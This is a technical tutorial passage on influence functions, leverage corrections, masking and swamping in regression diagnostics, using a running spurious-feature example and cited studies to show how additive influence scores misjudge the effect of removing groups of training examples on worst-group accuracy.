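$$h_i = \hat p_i\,(1-\hat p_i)\;x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i ,$$

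where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability of the positive class for example i, and H is the Hessian of the summed training loss. The last factor measures how unusual the example's features are relative to the data. The first two depend on the model's confidence. Their product is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it assigns a probability of 0.99 to one class. Two examples with identical features always have the same leverage in logistic regression, as in linear regression, but here the leverage depends on the fitted model as well as on the features.

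Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the scores with retraining on five two-class tasks:

- telling artificial from natural sounds
- telling cats from dogs
- telling trucks from cars
- telling dogs from fish
- telling spam from ordinary email

For the images and sounds, the model was a logistic regression trained on the outputs of a pretrained network with fixed weights. For the emails, the inputs were word counts. The datasets had 1,600 to 9,600 training examples and 512 to 3,294 features.

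Each experiment removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, chosen either at random or from clusters of similar examples. The experiments measured how this changed predicted probabilities on test examples, test loss, and loss on the original training set. The influence function typically underestimated these effects, while the rescaled scores were close to the results of retraining and of full Newton steps, though less accurate on the audio dataset. Because the rescaled scores are sums of single-example scores, they cannot represent interactions between the removed examples.

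On the cat and dog images, the influence function also put the sets in the wrong order, because how much it underestimated each set's effect depended on how the researchers had chosen the set. The rescaled scores kept the right order. This helps explain why influence scores often correlate well with actual effects despite being too small. If most examples have similar leverage, dividing by 1 − h multiplies all scores by nearly the same number. The correlation breaks down when some sets contain examples with much higher leverage than those in other sets.

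Rubinstein and Hopkins also added a mislabelled image to the training data for the truck and car task, estimated how removing it would change the model's output on that same image, and repeated this for a number of images. The influence function tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled score came much closer. This test suits the leverage correction particularly well because a mislabelled example most directly affects the model's prediction for that example. An engineer investigating a failing group needs to know the effect on other images, which also depends on how much their features have in common with those of the mislabelled image.

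### When the correction hardly matters

In a regression without a penalty, the leverages of all n examples add up to d, the number of coefficients, if the data determine every coefficient. The average leverage is therefore d/n, which is small when there are many examples per coefficient. A penalty lowers it further because it adds curvature that remains when examples are removed from the training set. When leverage is small, influence functions and rescaled scores should agree.

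Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments support this. They trained on random subsamples of 40,000 film reviews with 512 features each. The influence function and the rescaled score were similar on large subsamples. On smaller ones, the influence function became less accurate while the rescaled score stayed much closer to retraining, though it too became imprecise on the smallest. The dog and fish task has 2,048 features but only 1,800 examples. On that task, the influence function was accurate only with a strong penalty, while the rescaled score was accurate at every penalty they tried.

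Other evidence suggests that, in the last layer of a neural network, the correction often makes little difference to which examples rank near the top. Dorseuil and colleagues compared two scores that differed only in the leverage correction, using each to predict which training examples are most exposed to an attacker who tries to identify the training data. For each task, they measured the actual exposure by training 200 networks on random halves of the data. On CIFAR-10, the 5% of examples with the highest corrected scores contained 62.8% of the most exposed 1%, compared with 62.2% for the uncorrected scores. Across eight combinations of dataset and model, neither score was consistently better. The test did not measure whether the scores were the right size, and exposure to an attack is a different target from a group's loss.

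### The majority examples in the running example

The ridge regression in the running example has two coefficients and 100 training examples, so its leverages are low. Adding the penalty to $X^{\top}X$ gives a matrix with rows (2, 9) and (9, 101). We can calculate from its inverse that raising one majority example's label by one unit raises both the core weight and the spurious weight by 1/110.

The features of a majority example are 0.1 and 1, so its own score rises by 1.1/110, which makes its leverage 0.01. The features of a minority example are 0.1 and −1, so the minority score falls by 0.9/110, or 0.0082. A majority example has a fitted value of 0.909 and therefore a residual of 0.091. Deleting it raises the minority score by

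$$0.0082 \times 0.091 = 0.00074$$

according to the influence function, and by 0.00074/0.99 = 0.00075 exactly.

The leverage correction thus raises the score by 1%, and it could not raise it much more for any set of 95 identical examples. If each had a leverage above 1/95, raising all their labels by one unit would raise their shared fitted value by more than one unit, which is impossible in least squares, with or without a ridge penalty. The correction factor therefore cannot exceed 95/94. The influence function already estimates the effect of deleting one majority example almost exactly, and that effect is small because 94 identical examples remain.

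## Masking: influential examples that hide one another

In the running example, the majority examples hide one another's influence. This is called *masking*. Influential examples look harmless when considered one at a time because others like them stay in the data. Roberts, Zheng and Martin, in *An adaptive, automatic multiple-case deletion technique for detecting influence in regression*, describe a masked observation as one whose influence becomes apparent only after the analyst deletes one or more others. They warn that single-deletion diagnostics, such as Cook's distance, can miss it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, treat the search for influential points as a series of statistical tests, in which masking produces false negatives. In their simulated data with strong masking, a leave-one-out measure found far fewer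 of the influential points than a method that compared each point with many random subsets of the data.

Statisticians have known about masking for nearly as long as they have used influence diagnostics. According to Huang and colleagues' history, Hampel remarked in 1974 that masking makes it hard to identify several outliers at once. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch discussed it in their 1980 book on regression diagnostics and suggested deleting points step by step. In 1986, Atkinson proposed looking for possible outliers with a regression method that resists them before applying single-point measures. In 1995, Lawrance examined how deleting a pair of points affects Cook's distance. He found, as Chatterjee and Hadi had for a wider range of measures, that the degree of masking depends on the two points' residuals, their leverages and their cross-leverage, a quantity that links the two points.

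### The exact effect of removing a set

The *cross-leverage* of two training examples, written $h_{ij}$, is the amount by which the fitted value of example i rises if the label of example j rises by one unit:

$$h_{ij} = x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_j .$$

The cross-leverage between two examples is the same in both directions. It equals their leverage when the examples are identical, and it can be negative when their inputs point in different directions. Huang and colleagues show that its absolute value never exceeds $\sqrt{h_i h_j}$, so two examples with low leverage cannot have a high cross-leverage.

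To remove a set S of k examples, collect these quantities in a k × k matrix M, with leverages on the diagonal and cross-leverages elsewhere. The argument for deleting one example then carries over. Let $\tilde y_S$ be the values that a model trained without S would predict for its members. Deleting the set is equivalent to changing its labels from $y_S$ to $\tilde y_S$, and the fitted values move by M times the change in the labels:

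$$\tilde y_S - \hat y_S = M(\tilde y_S - y_S), \qquad\text{so}\qquad y_S - \tilde y_S = (I-M)^{-1} r_S .$$

Write $a_S$ for the list of the members' $a_i$, which say how far the prediction for the test input z moves per unit of each label. Removing the set changes that prediction by exactly

$$-\,a_S^{\top}(I-M)^{-1}r_S .$$

Hu and colleagues prove this formula with a matrix identity. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) gives a short proof of an equivalent formula that also covers ridge regression. If the set has one member, M is its leverage h, and the formula reduces to the familiar division by 1 − h.

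The inverse is the sum of the infinite series $I + M + M^2 + \dots$, which we can picture as repeated refitting. We first change the label of every example in the set to its current fitted value and refit. This moves the fitted values by $M$ times the change in the labels, so the two differ again. We then set the labels to the new fitted values, refit, and repeat. The labels converge to $\tilde y_S$, where the examples no longer affect the fit.

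The influence function includes only the first of these changes. It replaces $(I-M)^{-1}$ with $I$, which ignores both leverages and cross-leverages. The leverage-corrected sum, which adds up the exact effects of single deletions, keeps the diagonal of $I-M$ but sets all the cross-leverages to zero. In effect, it completes the relabelling of each example while keeping the other labels in the set at their original values. A Newton step for the whole set includes both leverages and cross-leverages.

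With a single feature and no constant term, the result is easier to read. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show that removing S lowers the slope by

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} x_i^2}.$$

At the least-squares slope, the products $x_i r_i$ sum to zero over the whole dataset. Removing S leaves an imbalance equal to the numerator, and the slope has to move until the products for the remaining examples sum to zero again. The denominator is the sum of squared features over the remaining examples, and the larger it is, the less the slope moves. The numerator is a plain sum over the removed examples, so only the denominator makes the effect non-additive. The influence function sums the squared features over all the data, including the removed examples, and the leverage-corrected sum leaves out only one example at a time. Both therefore use too large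 a denominator when the removed examples contributed most of the sum of squared features.

### Copies of one example

The earlier example has label 10, leverage 0.9 and a fitted value of 9, which falls to 0 if the example is deleted. If ten identical examples, each with leverage 0.09, replace it, together they have the same effect on the fit. Each again has a fitted value of 9 and a residual of 1.

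Removing all ten lowers the fitted value by 9. The influence function estimates 0.09 × 1 for each copy, or 0.9 for the ten, which is too small by a factor of ten, as before. Dividing by 1 − h corrected the estimate completely for the single example, but here 1 − h is 0.91, so the estimate rises only to 0.99.

For c copies in general, every entry of M is h and every residual is r. Each round of relabelling is then ch times as large as the last, and the rounds add up to r/(1 − ch). Removing all the copies changes the prediction for z by −c a r/(1 − ch), where a is the response to one copy's label. Dividing this by the exact effect of removing one copy gives

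$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

With ten copies (c = 10) and a leverage of h = 0.09, removing all ten has 91 times the effect of removing one, compared with 10 times if the effects were additive. Hu and colleagues derive this ratio and prove that it always exceeds c and grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. For ten copies, it is 11 at a leverage of 0.01, 19 at 0.05 and 901 at 0.099.

Copies also reduce one another's leverage. If only one of the ten were in the data, it would have a leverage of 0.47 and a residual of 5.3. Each additional copy lowers both values, so every point in the cluster looks more ordinary even as the cluster moves the fit further. An analyst who checks residuals and leverages one point at a time may therefore miss a cluster that determines the result.

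### Amplification and cancellation

Hu and colleagues distinguish two ways additivity fails. In *amplification*, removing a set has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' effects, as with the copies. In *cancellation*, removing a set has a smaller effect than removing only some of its members, because removing the rest pushes the prediction back.

Both follow from the exact formula for two examples. Deleting them is equivalent to lowering the first label by

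$$y_1-\tilde y_1 = \frac{(1-h_2)\,r_1 + h_{12}\,r_2}{(1-h_1)(1-h_2)-h_{12}^2}$$

and the second by the same expression with the indices exchanged. In the denominator the cross-leverage appears squared, so it always enlarges the result. In the numerator it can add to the residual or subtract from it, depending on the signs.

Suppose both examples have a leverage of 0.4, and lowering either label by one unit lowers the prediction for some test input by one unit. Deleting the examples separately or together then lowers the prediction as follows.

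| Cross-leverage | Residuals | First deleted | Second deleted | Sum of the two | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.3 | 1 and 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| −0.3 | 0.3 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 1.44 |

The second row shows amplification. In the third row, deleting the second example raises the model's prediction for the first by 0.5. This changes the first example's residual from 0.3 to −0.2, so its label now lies below the fit instead of above it. Deleting the first example as well therefore raises the test prediction slightly, and the test prediction falls less in total than when only the second example is deleted.

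Either effect can make a ranking based on exact single deletions select the wrong set. For amplification, Hu and colleagues consider two equal-sized clusters of identical examples, one with higher leverage than the other. They prove that the examples with the largest single effects can be in the low-leverage cluster even when removing the high-leverage cluster would change the prediction more. For cancellation, they prove that the ranking is always right if all cross-leverages are zero, but that if two examples with label errors have non-zero cross-leverage, some ratio of the errors makes the ranking pick the wrong pair. Like their result on single examples, these theorems do not show how often such failures occur.

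Because of masking, the most influential example may not belong to the most influential set. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example of a five-point regression in which the point with the largest individual effect is not in the most influential set of three. Removing that set makes the fitted line flat. A procedure that repeatedly deletes the most influential point and refits also fails here, because the first point it deletes is outside the set.

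Huang and colleagues prove that two points can mask each other almost perfectly. Their regression has one feature and no constant term, with one point at (λ, λ) and another at (λ, λ + b), where b is fixed and λ grows without limit. Deleting either point leaves the slope near 1 because the other point remains, so the two individual effects and their sum tend to zero. If both are deleted, the slope is determined by the remaining examples, and the true change tends to the difference between 1 and that slope.

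Suppose that the other examples have a slope of −1 and that their squared features add up to 1,000. With λ = 1,000 and b = 0, deleting either far point alone lowers the slope by about 0.001, but deleting both lowers it by 2.0. Computing the exact effect of each deletion revealed the lone outlier that the influence function had missed, but it does not help with a pair, because these small single effects are already exact.

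### Ten points that determine a slope

Huang and colleagues then looked for masking in less extreme data. The dataset with ten outliers described earlier is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend within each part of the data reverses when the parts are combined. The ten outliers follow the same downward trend as the ordinary points, but along a line 40 units higher. A regression line fitted to all the points slopes upward from one cluster to the other.

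In their second dataset, the ordinary points are *poorly conditioned*, meaning they barely determine a slope. These points have a feature standard deviation of about 0.03, and their labels are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ten outliers lie around a feature value of −1 and a label of −9. The fitted slope is 7.40 with the outliers and −1.04 without them, so the steep upward trend comes entirely from 1% of the data. The slope of −1.04 is not evidence of a downward trend, because a simple calculation puts its standard error at about 1.

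The researchers asked several methods to find at most ten points whose removal would make the slope negative. The two additive methods gave these results:

| | Simpson's paradox | Poor conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope with all points | 0.52 | 7.40 |
| Slope without the ten outliers | −0.99 | −1.04 |
| Slope predicted by the influence function without its chosen ten | 0.46 | 6.72 |
| Slope predicted by the leverage-corrected sum without its chosen ten | 0.46 | 6.67 |
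| Slope after refitting without the chosen ten | 0.28 | 5.38 |

(The paper also reports slopes of 0.59 and 8.45 for all the points. The lower figures match its fits without a constant term.)

Both methods failed on both datasets, with or without a re-run. The basic version of a third method, which searches for the smallest set of points whose removal brings the slope to zero, also failed, returning 122 points for the first dataset and 1,001 for the second. Methods that delete one point at a time and refit after each deletion found exactly the ten outliers.

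The one-feature formula explains most of the error in the estimated size of the effect. If we ignore the constant term, removing the outliers reduces the sum of squared features from roughly 6,500 to 250 in the Simpson data and from about 11 to 1 in the poorly conditioned data. Even with exactly the right ten points, the influence function would have underestimated the effect of removing them by factors of about 26 and 11, respectively.

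The error in selection has a different source. In the Simpson data, both methods chose eight of the outliers and two ordinary points. A line fitted to the ordinary points alone would miss the centre of the outlying cluster by 40 units. The line fitted to all the points misses it by only about 1.6, by a rough calculation from how the data were generated. The outliers scatter around their centre by more than one unit, so one or two of them probably lie on or below the fitted line. Deleting such a point alone would leave the slope unchanged or raise it, so the point ranks below some ordinary ones. But leaving two outliers in the data is enough to keep the slope positive.

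Huang and colleagues found the same failures in real data. In a dataset of 65,539 gene-expression measurements from the mouse brain, removing 172 particular points lowers a slope from 0.536 to −0.003. The additive methods removed 656 points, and the slope after refitting was still 0.355. These methods also failed on a reduced dataset of 340 house sales, in which three houses account for the positive relationship between price and pool size. In two other datasets, on plants and trees, every method found the one or two points that mattered.

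In all the failures, the outliers had higher leverage than any ordinary point, so plotting the leverages or the data would have revealed them. Huang and colleagues recommend such plots for this reason. The plots work because the clusters are small. Each point in a cluster of ten near-copies must have a leverage close to 0.1 before 1 − ch gets close to zero, and a leverage of 0.1 stands out in a dataset of 1,000 points with one feature.

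### Removing the majority examples

The majority examples in the running example would not stand out on the same plot. Each has a leverage of 0.01, slightly below the dataset's average of 0.0115. Since they are identical, the cross-leverage between any two of them is also 0.01. Ninety of them have a total leverage of 0.9, the same as the ten copies with leverage 0.09 each.

Suppose that an engineer wants to know what would happen to the minority group without 90 of the 95 majority examples. According to the influence function, the 90 deletions should raise the minority score by 0.067, from −0.579 to −0.512. The model would still misclassify the group. Correcting for leverage changes the estimated score only to −0.511. Refitting the model raises the score by 0.669, to +0.091, and the model classifies the whole group correctly. The influence function is too small by a factor of exactly

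$$\frac{1}{1-90\times 0.01} = 10 .$$

The factor depends on how many examples the engineer removes:

| Majority examples removed | Minority score estimated by the influence function | Minority score after refitting | Actual change ÷ estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.571 | −0.570 | 1.11 |
| 50 | −0.541 | −0.504 | 2 |
| 80 | −0.519 | −0.281 | 5 |
| 90 | −0.512 | +0.091 | 10 |
| 95 | −0.508 | +0.835 | 20 |

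An engineer who checked the estimate by removing ten examples would find it nearly perfect. Extrapolating from that result, the engineer would predict a minority score of about −0.5 even with the entire majority removed, and could reasonably conclude that the majority examples have little to do with the failure.

Removing 90 majority examples leaves five in each group, so the spurious feature no longer predicts the label and its weight is exactly zero. The model then relies only on the core feature and gives every example a score of 0.091. Worst-group accuracy rises from zero to 100%. This deletion has the same effect as randomly discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size.

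The influence function badly misestimates the size of the effect, but it gets every sign right. It marks each of the 95 majority examples as harmful to the minority score and each of the five minority examples as helpful. An engineer who ignored the predicted total, deleted examples in order of their scores and refitted from time to time would repair the model at the 89th deletion. The same procedure would not have worked with ten deletions in the Simpson data, because the ranking itself put two ordinary points ahead of two outliers.

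The ranking succeeds in the running example partly because the majority examples are identical, so none can rank below the others. Real majority examples differ from one another. The residual in the running example is only 0.091, so if the fitted values varied by much more than that, the model would overshoot some of the labels. Deleting one of the overshot examples alone would lower the minority score, so the example would appear helpful to the minority group even under an exact leave-one-out score, although the group might do better if it were deleted along with the other majority examples.

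This kind of overshooting cannot happen in logistic regression, because a predicted probability never passes the label. Masking may therefore distort rankings less there, but this is only an inference from the form of the residual. Huang and colleagues list models with constrained residuals among the cases that still need study.

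## Swamping: useful minority examples that look like the problem

In the running example, the majority examples look harmless, but the five minority examples look like outliers because the model fits them much worse than the rest. This second error is called *swamping*, in which a sound example looks suspect because other examples have pulled the fit away from it.

Zhao and colleagues describe swamping as a false positive, in which an analyst classifies a non-influential point as influential, and masking as a false negative. In *The Detection of Influential Subsets in Linear Regression Using an Influence Matrix*, Peña and Yohai (1992) say swamping occurs when hidden outliers make a sound point look like an outlier. These definitions can give different results for the same point, because a sound point may have a large effect on the fit.

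### Sound points that look like outliers

Peña and Yohai illustrate both errors with eight points close to the line y = 1 + x, at x = 1 to 8, and two more points at x = 12. In the swamping version, the two extra points have labels of 13 and 7, so the first lies on the line and the second 6 units below it. The least-squares line passes between them, with a slope of 0.73. The sound point at x = 12 then has a residual of 2.2, and its Cook's distance is about 15 times that of any other sound point. Without the outlier, its residual would be almost zero.

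This sound point has a large Cook's distance because it counteracts the outlier. Deleting it lowers the slope to 0.57, further from the true value of 1, while deleting the outlier raises the slope to 1.00. Cook's distance ignores the direction of the change, so it is large for both points. But it is larger for the outlier, so an analyst who deleted one point at a time and refitted would remove the outlier first.

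In the masking version, the two extra points have labels of 19 and 20, well above the line, and they pull the fit in the same direction. The point with label 19 has a smaller Cook's distance than the sound point at x = 1 (0.23 compared with 0.29), and the sound point at x = 8 has the largest residual. The two outliers therefore mask each other and make sound points look suspect.

An artificial dataset by Hawkins, Bradu and Kass shows both errors on a larger scale. Of its 75 observations, each with three features, 14 have high leverage because their inputs are unusual. Ten of these are outliers, and the other four have sound labels. Peña and Yohai report that the only large Cook's distances belong to sound high-leverage points, so an analyst who deleted the highest-ranked observations would start with the wrong ones. R Documentation's *Hawkins, Bradu, Kass's Artificial Data* counts all 14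 as outliers. SAS's *Robust Regression Examples* separates the two groups with a regression that resists outliers, in which the ten have large residuals and the four have small ones.

Testing points in groups doesn't always solve the problem. Peña and Yohai examined six outliers and the four points that follow them in data on international phone calls in Belgium. A standard test statistic for outliers was higher for the four later points (6.5) than for the six outliers (5.5). After removing the six outliers, they judged three of the four later points to be sound, but the other looked like an outlier.

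Peña and Yohai's method compares how deleting each point changes all the fitted values, and looks for groups of points with similar or opposite effects. In the ten-point swamping example, it gives the outlier and the sound point at x = 12 large weights of opposite sign. The weights show that the two points conflict, but other evidence is needed to tell which one is wrong. For the Hawkins data, Peña and Yohai deleted each set in turn and found that the four sound points passed the outlier test without the ten outliers, but the outliers still failed it without the sound points.

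### Diagnostics designed to prevent swamping

Statisticians have tried to prevent swamping by comparing each point with a clean part of the data. Zhao and colleagues list several earlier procedures that delete more than one point at a time, including Hadi and Simonoff's from 1993. Zhao and colleagues' own method is for data with more features than examples, where ordinary least squares has no unique solution. It builds on a leave-one-out measure of how much deleting a point changes the correlations between the features and the label.

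This measure roughly compares a point's own contribution to the correlations with the average contribution of the other points. If a few extreme points shift that average far enough, every sound point ends up far from it. Zhao and colleagues showed this with 100 simulated points, ten of them influential, and 1,000 features. As they made the ten more extreme, the leave-one-out measure still found all of them, but the share of other points it wrongly flagged rose from 1.8% to 100%. In the simulation with strong masking, where the measure missed many of the influential points, it also wrongly flagged up to 15% of the others.

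The proposed method, MIP, repeats the comparison on many random subsets of the data. It takes the smallest value across subsets to protect against swamping, because a sound point should look ordinary in at least one subset with few influential points. It takes the largest value to protect against masking. MIP alternates between the two until it has a presumed clean set with at least half the data, then tests every other point against that set. In the swamping simulation, it found all the influential points and wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of the others.

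Zhao and colleagues also added ten artificial influential points to real gene-expression data. The leave-one-out measure and MIP both found all ten, but the leave-one-out measure wrongly flagged 58.5% of the other points, compared with 0.8% for MIP.

Barry, Bhagwat and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithm-based multiple detection influence measure for high dimensional regression using expectile*, cite a finding that MIP is ineffective against swamping. In their own simulations, however, its false-positive rate stayed below 5%, even on data designed to cause swamping. Its main weakness there was that it missed more than half of the influential points when contamination was mild or moderate. Their alternative, which uses correlations more sensitive to the tails of the data, found nearly all the influential points and also kept false positives below 5%.

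Correlated features make swamping worse for some diagnostics. *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression* (Soale and Lukman, 2025) proposes an adaptive Cook's distance. For each observation, the method fits a regression that gives nearby observations more weight, then measures how far its slopes depart from the main direction shared by all these local regressions. In an example with 100 observations and five outliers, the ordinary Cook's distance flagged more sound points when the features were correlated, while the adaptive version flagged only true outliers. For its repeated simulations, the paper reports only the proportion of outliers each method found, so the direct evidence of less swamping comes from individual datasets.

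### When most of the data carry the spurious feature

All of these methods judge whether a point is sound by comparing it with the bulk of the data. Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that influential points make up less than half the data, and MIP requires a clean set containing at least half. This is reasonable in their simulations, because they generated most of the data from the true model and then replaced a few points.

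In worst-group failures, the majority of the training examples can be the source of the problem. In the running example, 95% of the training examples lead the model to rely on the spurious feature, and only the other 5% contradict it. A diagnostic that uses the 95% as its standard will flag these corrective examples as contamination. A robust fit might then discard them, which would make the model rely on the spurious feature even more.

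We can check this in the running example with a simple robust method, which fits the ridge regression without the five training examples whose omission makes its objective smallest. These are exactly the five minority examples, and omitting them reduces the objective from 16.5 to 0.98. Omitting five majority examples instead would hardly reduce it.

Deleting each set in turn, as Peña and Yohai do, would not resolve the conflict here. Without the minority examples, the model gives the majority examples a score of 0.99, and without the majority examples, it gives the minority examples a score of 0.83. Each group fits well without the other, so the majority looks like the sound part of the data only because it is larger.

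These assumptions and this small calculation suggest that robust diagnostics discard minority groups in practice, but none of the diagnostic papers above measures worst-group accuracy. The inference applies only when the majority causes the failure. If a small cluster of outliers distorts an otherwise sound model, as in Huang and colleagues' data with ten outlying points, the classical assumption is correct.

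### The minority examples in the running example

The standard diagnostics single out the minority examples in the running example very clearly:

| | One majority example | One minority example |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.09 | 1.58 |
| Leverage | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Cook's distance | 0.0003 | 0.40 |
| Estimated change in the minority score after deletion | +0.0007 | −0.063 |

A minority example's influence on the minority score is about 84 times that of a majority example, and its Cook's distance, computed with the ridge leverages, is over 1,000 times as large. Soale and Lukman rescale their distances to run from 0 to 1 and flag any that are more than two standard deviations above the mean. Applied to the ordinary Cook's distances here, this rule gives a cutoff of 0.49. It flags all five minority examples, which have a value of 1, and none of the majority examples, which have a value of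 0.

The minority examples stand out because the majority is so large. If an engineer removes 90 of the 95 majority examples and refits the model, the ten remaining examples all have a residual of 0.91 and a leverage of 0.1. Their Cook's distances are therefore equal too, and the minority examples no longer stand out.

This is swamping under Peña and Yohai's definition, because the minority examples have correct labels and only look like outliers. It doesn't meet Zhao and colleagues' definition, because the minority examples are influential. Cook's distance correctly indicates that deleting one of them would change the fit considerably, but a large effect doesn't mean the example is harmful.

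If the engineer makes this mistake and deletes all five, the minority score falls from −0.579 to −0.970, so the model misclassifies minority inputs by a wider margin. Yet the deletion would look like a success on the remaining training data, where the sum of squared residuals falls from 13.2 to 0.01.

A signed score for the minority group would have prevented this, because it marks each minority example as helpful. The influence function's estimates for the five deletions add up to a fall of 0.31, while deleting all five examples actually causes a fall of 0.39. The estimated total is too small because the examples partly mask one another, but its sign is correct.

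### Rare examples and wrong labels

Engineers also look for wrong labels by searching for examples the model fits badly. They can rank the training examples by loss, by *gradient norm* (the size of the loss gradient) or by *self-influence*, the estimated rise in an example's own loss if it were removed from the training data. For squared loss, an example's self-influence is 2hr², where h is its leverage and r is its residual. All three scores grow with the residual, so a rare but correctly labelled example can score as highly as a mislabelled one.

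In a dataset with a spurious feature, label errors can be confused with minority examples because a wrong label can move a majority example into a minority group. For example, a landbird on land that is mislabeled as a waterbird is counted as a waterbird on land, which is a minority group. Only the bird itself, the core feature, distinguishes the error from a real member of the group. If 1% of the landbirds on land were mislabeled this way, Waterbirds would have about 35 such errors, compared with 56 training examples in the whole group. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that the benchmark contains some wrong labels but does not give the number.

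To see how the scores treat the two kinds of example, change the label of one majority example in the running example from 1 to −1 and refit the model:

| | Mislabelled example | One minority example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared residual | 3.57 | 2.44 |
| Gradient norm | 3.80 | 3.14 |
| Self-influence | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Change in the majority score after deletion | +0.019 | +0.013 |
| Change in the minority score after deletion | −0.016 | −0.065 |

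Loss and gradient norm rank the mislabelled example first, followed by the five minority examples. An engineer who knew there was exactly one error would delete the right example, but removing the top 6% would also delete the whole minority group. Self-influence ranks all five minority examples above the mislabelled one because the minority examples have higher leverage, so removing the top 5% would delete the minority group and keep the error.

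The signed score for the minority group also fails to separate mislabeled examples from useful minority examples. It marks both as helpful, because a wrong label can also weaken the association between the spurious feature and the label. Deleting the mislabeled example would therefore slightly harm the minority group. The score measures which examples help that group, so it cannot replace a check of the labels.

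Comparing an example with others that have similar inputs gives better evidence. The mislabelled example has the same inputs as 94 others with the opposite label, whereas each minority example shares both its inputs and its label with four others. In real data, this comparison requires a measure of similarity that depends on the core feature. If the background dominates the measure, the nearest neighbours of a waterbird on land will mostly be landbirds, and its correct label will look wrong. The comparison also fails for a rare example with no close neighbours.

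Another option is to check the labels against a model that does not rely on the spurious feature, such as the regression trained on five examples from each group. Its predictions match the minority labels but not the wrong one. Its training set resembles the clean reference set in MIP, except that it is balanced across groups instead of representing the bulk of the data. Building this set requires some examples whose groups and labels are already known. If only a few examples are suspect, a person can look at the images instead.

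The regression studies above do not measure how often data cleaning removes minority groups from real datasets. LaBonte and colleagues provide indirect evidence that losing minority examples hurts neural networks. They equalised the two classes in Waterbirds by randomly deleting landbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell. The deletion cut the small group of landbirds on water to less than a third of its size. In CelebA, where the larger class has no small group, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy. But they did not use loss or influence to choose which examples to delete, and most of the deleted landbirds were majority examples.

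The same paper finds that, within each class, the features of minority groups vary more along their main direction than those of majority groups. Some minority examples may therefore lie unusually far from the centre of their class, where a distance-based outlier score would flag them. The researchers did not test such a score.

In neural networks, whether useful minority examples look like the problem probably depends on how closely the model fits its training data. A loss-based filter would target many of the minority examples in the heavily penalised Waterbirds network, but the standard network fitted almost all of them, so its final loss might not reveal rare examples or wrong labels. Poorly fitted examples are also not always useful minority examples. In Mulchandani and Kim's experiments, the network learned to rely on the artificial line from the hardest images that contained it.

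A direct test would need a dataset with known groups and known label errors. Researchers could delete the examples with the highest loss, gradient norm or self-influence, count how many were mislabelled and how many were correctly labelled minority examples, then retrain the model and measure worst-group accuracy.

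## Why good average agreement with retraining can hide group failures

In the running example, adding up influence scores underestimates the effect of removing 90 majority examples by a factor of ten. Yet on real data, such sums usually agree with retraining about which sets matter most. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* is the best-known comparison of the two and still the strongest evidence for adding up influence scores. Whether its results apply to a failing group depends on which sets the researchers removed and what they measured afterwards.

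### Removing up to a quarter of the data

The researchers trained logistic regressions on five datasets with 1,800 to 55,000 training examples. The tasks were predicting hospital readmissions, filtering spam, telling dogs from fish, recognising handwritten digits and finding sentences in which a chemical causes a disease. (For the ten digits they used softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes.)

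For each dataset, they constructed 1,700 sets containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, with slightly fewer for the digits, and retrained the model without each set. They wanted to make the influence function as inaccurate as possible, so they mostly chose examples that were likely to act together:

- 300 sets of similar examples, which had close values of one feature or belonged to the same cluster of features or loss gradients
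- 200 random sets, half of them drawn from a single class
- 1,200 sets of examples with a large positive or negative influence on the loss of one of six test examples, three of them random and three with the highest loss

The *Spearman correlation*, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 between the estimated and actual effects. These were effects on the model's score for a test example, its loss on that example and its total loss on the removed examples. The estimates usually had the right sign but were too small, sometimes by a large factor.

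The ranking was also accurate for sets that arose naturally. In the chemical and disease data, which had been labelled by 28 simple rules, the researchers removed the examples labelled by one rule at a time. The estimated and actual effects on overall test loss had a Spearman correlation of about 1. For the examples written by individual crowdworkers in MultiNLI, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the test data.

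Despite the number of sets tested, these results cover only part of the worst-group problem, because no set contained more than 25% of the data. In the running example, removing 25 of the 95 majority examples raises the minority score by 0.025, and the influence function estimates 0.019. The influence function would therefore have passed this test on the running example, because its large errors appear only when most of the majority is removed.

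The choice of sets also matters because the researchers used influence scores to select 1,200 of the 1,700. Examples that the influence function underrates were less likely to be in those 1,200, so a masked cluster would mostly have to appear among the 300 sets of similar examples.

The main experiments also measured effects on single test examples, without defining groups by a spurious feature. The chemical and disease data come closest to a group-specific test, because the researchers measured effects on positive and negative test examples separately. Each rule could assign only one of the two labels, and its examples helped the model on test examples with that label and harmed it on the others. The researchers warn that adding the two effects together would obscure this difference.

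### The cone condition

To explain why the estimates were too small but in the right order, the researchers looked for conditions under which the actual effect lies between the estimate and a fixed multiple of it:

$$\text{estimate} \;\le\; \text{actual effect} \;\le\; C \times \text{estimate},$$

with the inequalities reversed for negative effects. On a graph of actual against estimated effects, all sets then lie in a cone between two lines through the origin. The condition implies underestimation. It also implies some agreement in ranking if C is small, because no set can then be underestimated much more than another.

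The researchers proved the condition for two cases, up to error terms that shrink as the penalty on large weights grows. One is the loss on the removed examples themselves. The other is a test prediction when all the removed examples are copies of one example. For copies,

$$C = 1 + \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\lambda},$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian, which measures its curvature in the steepest direction.

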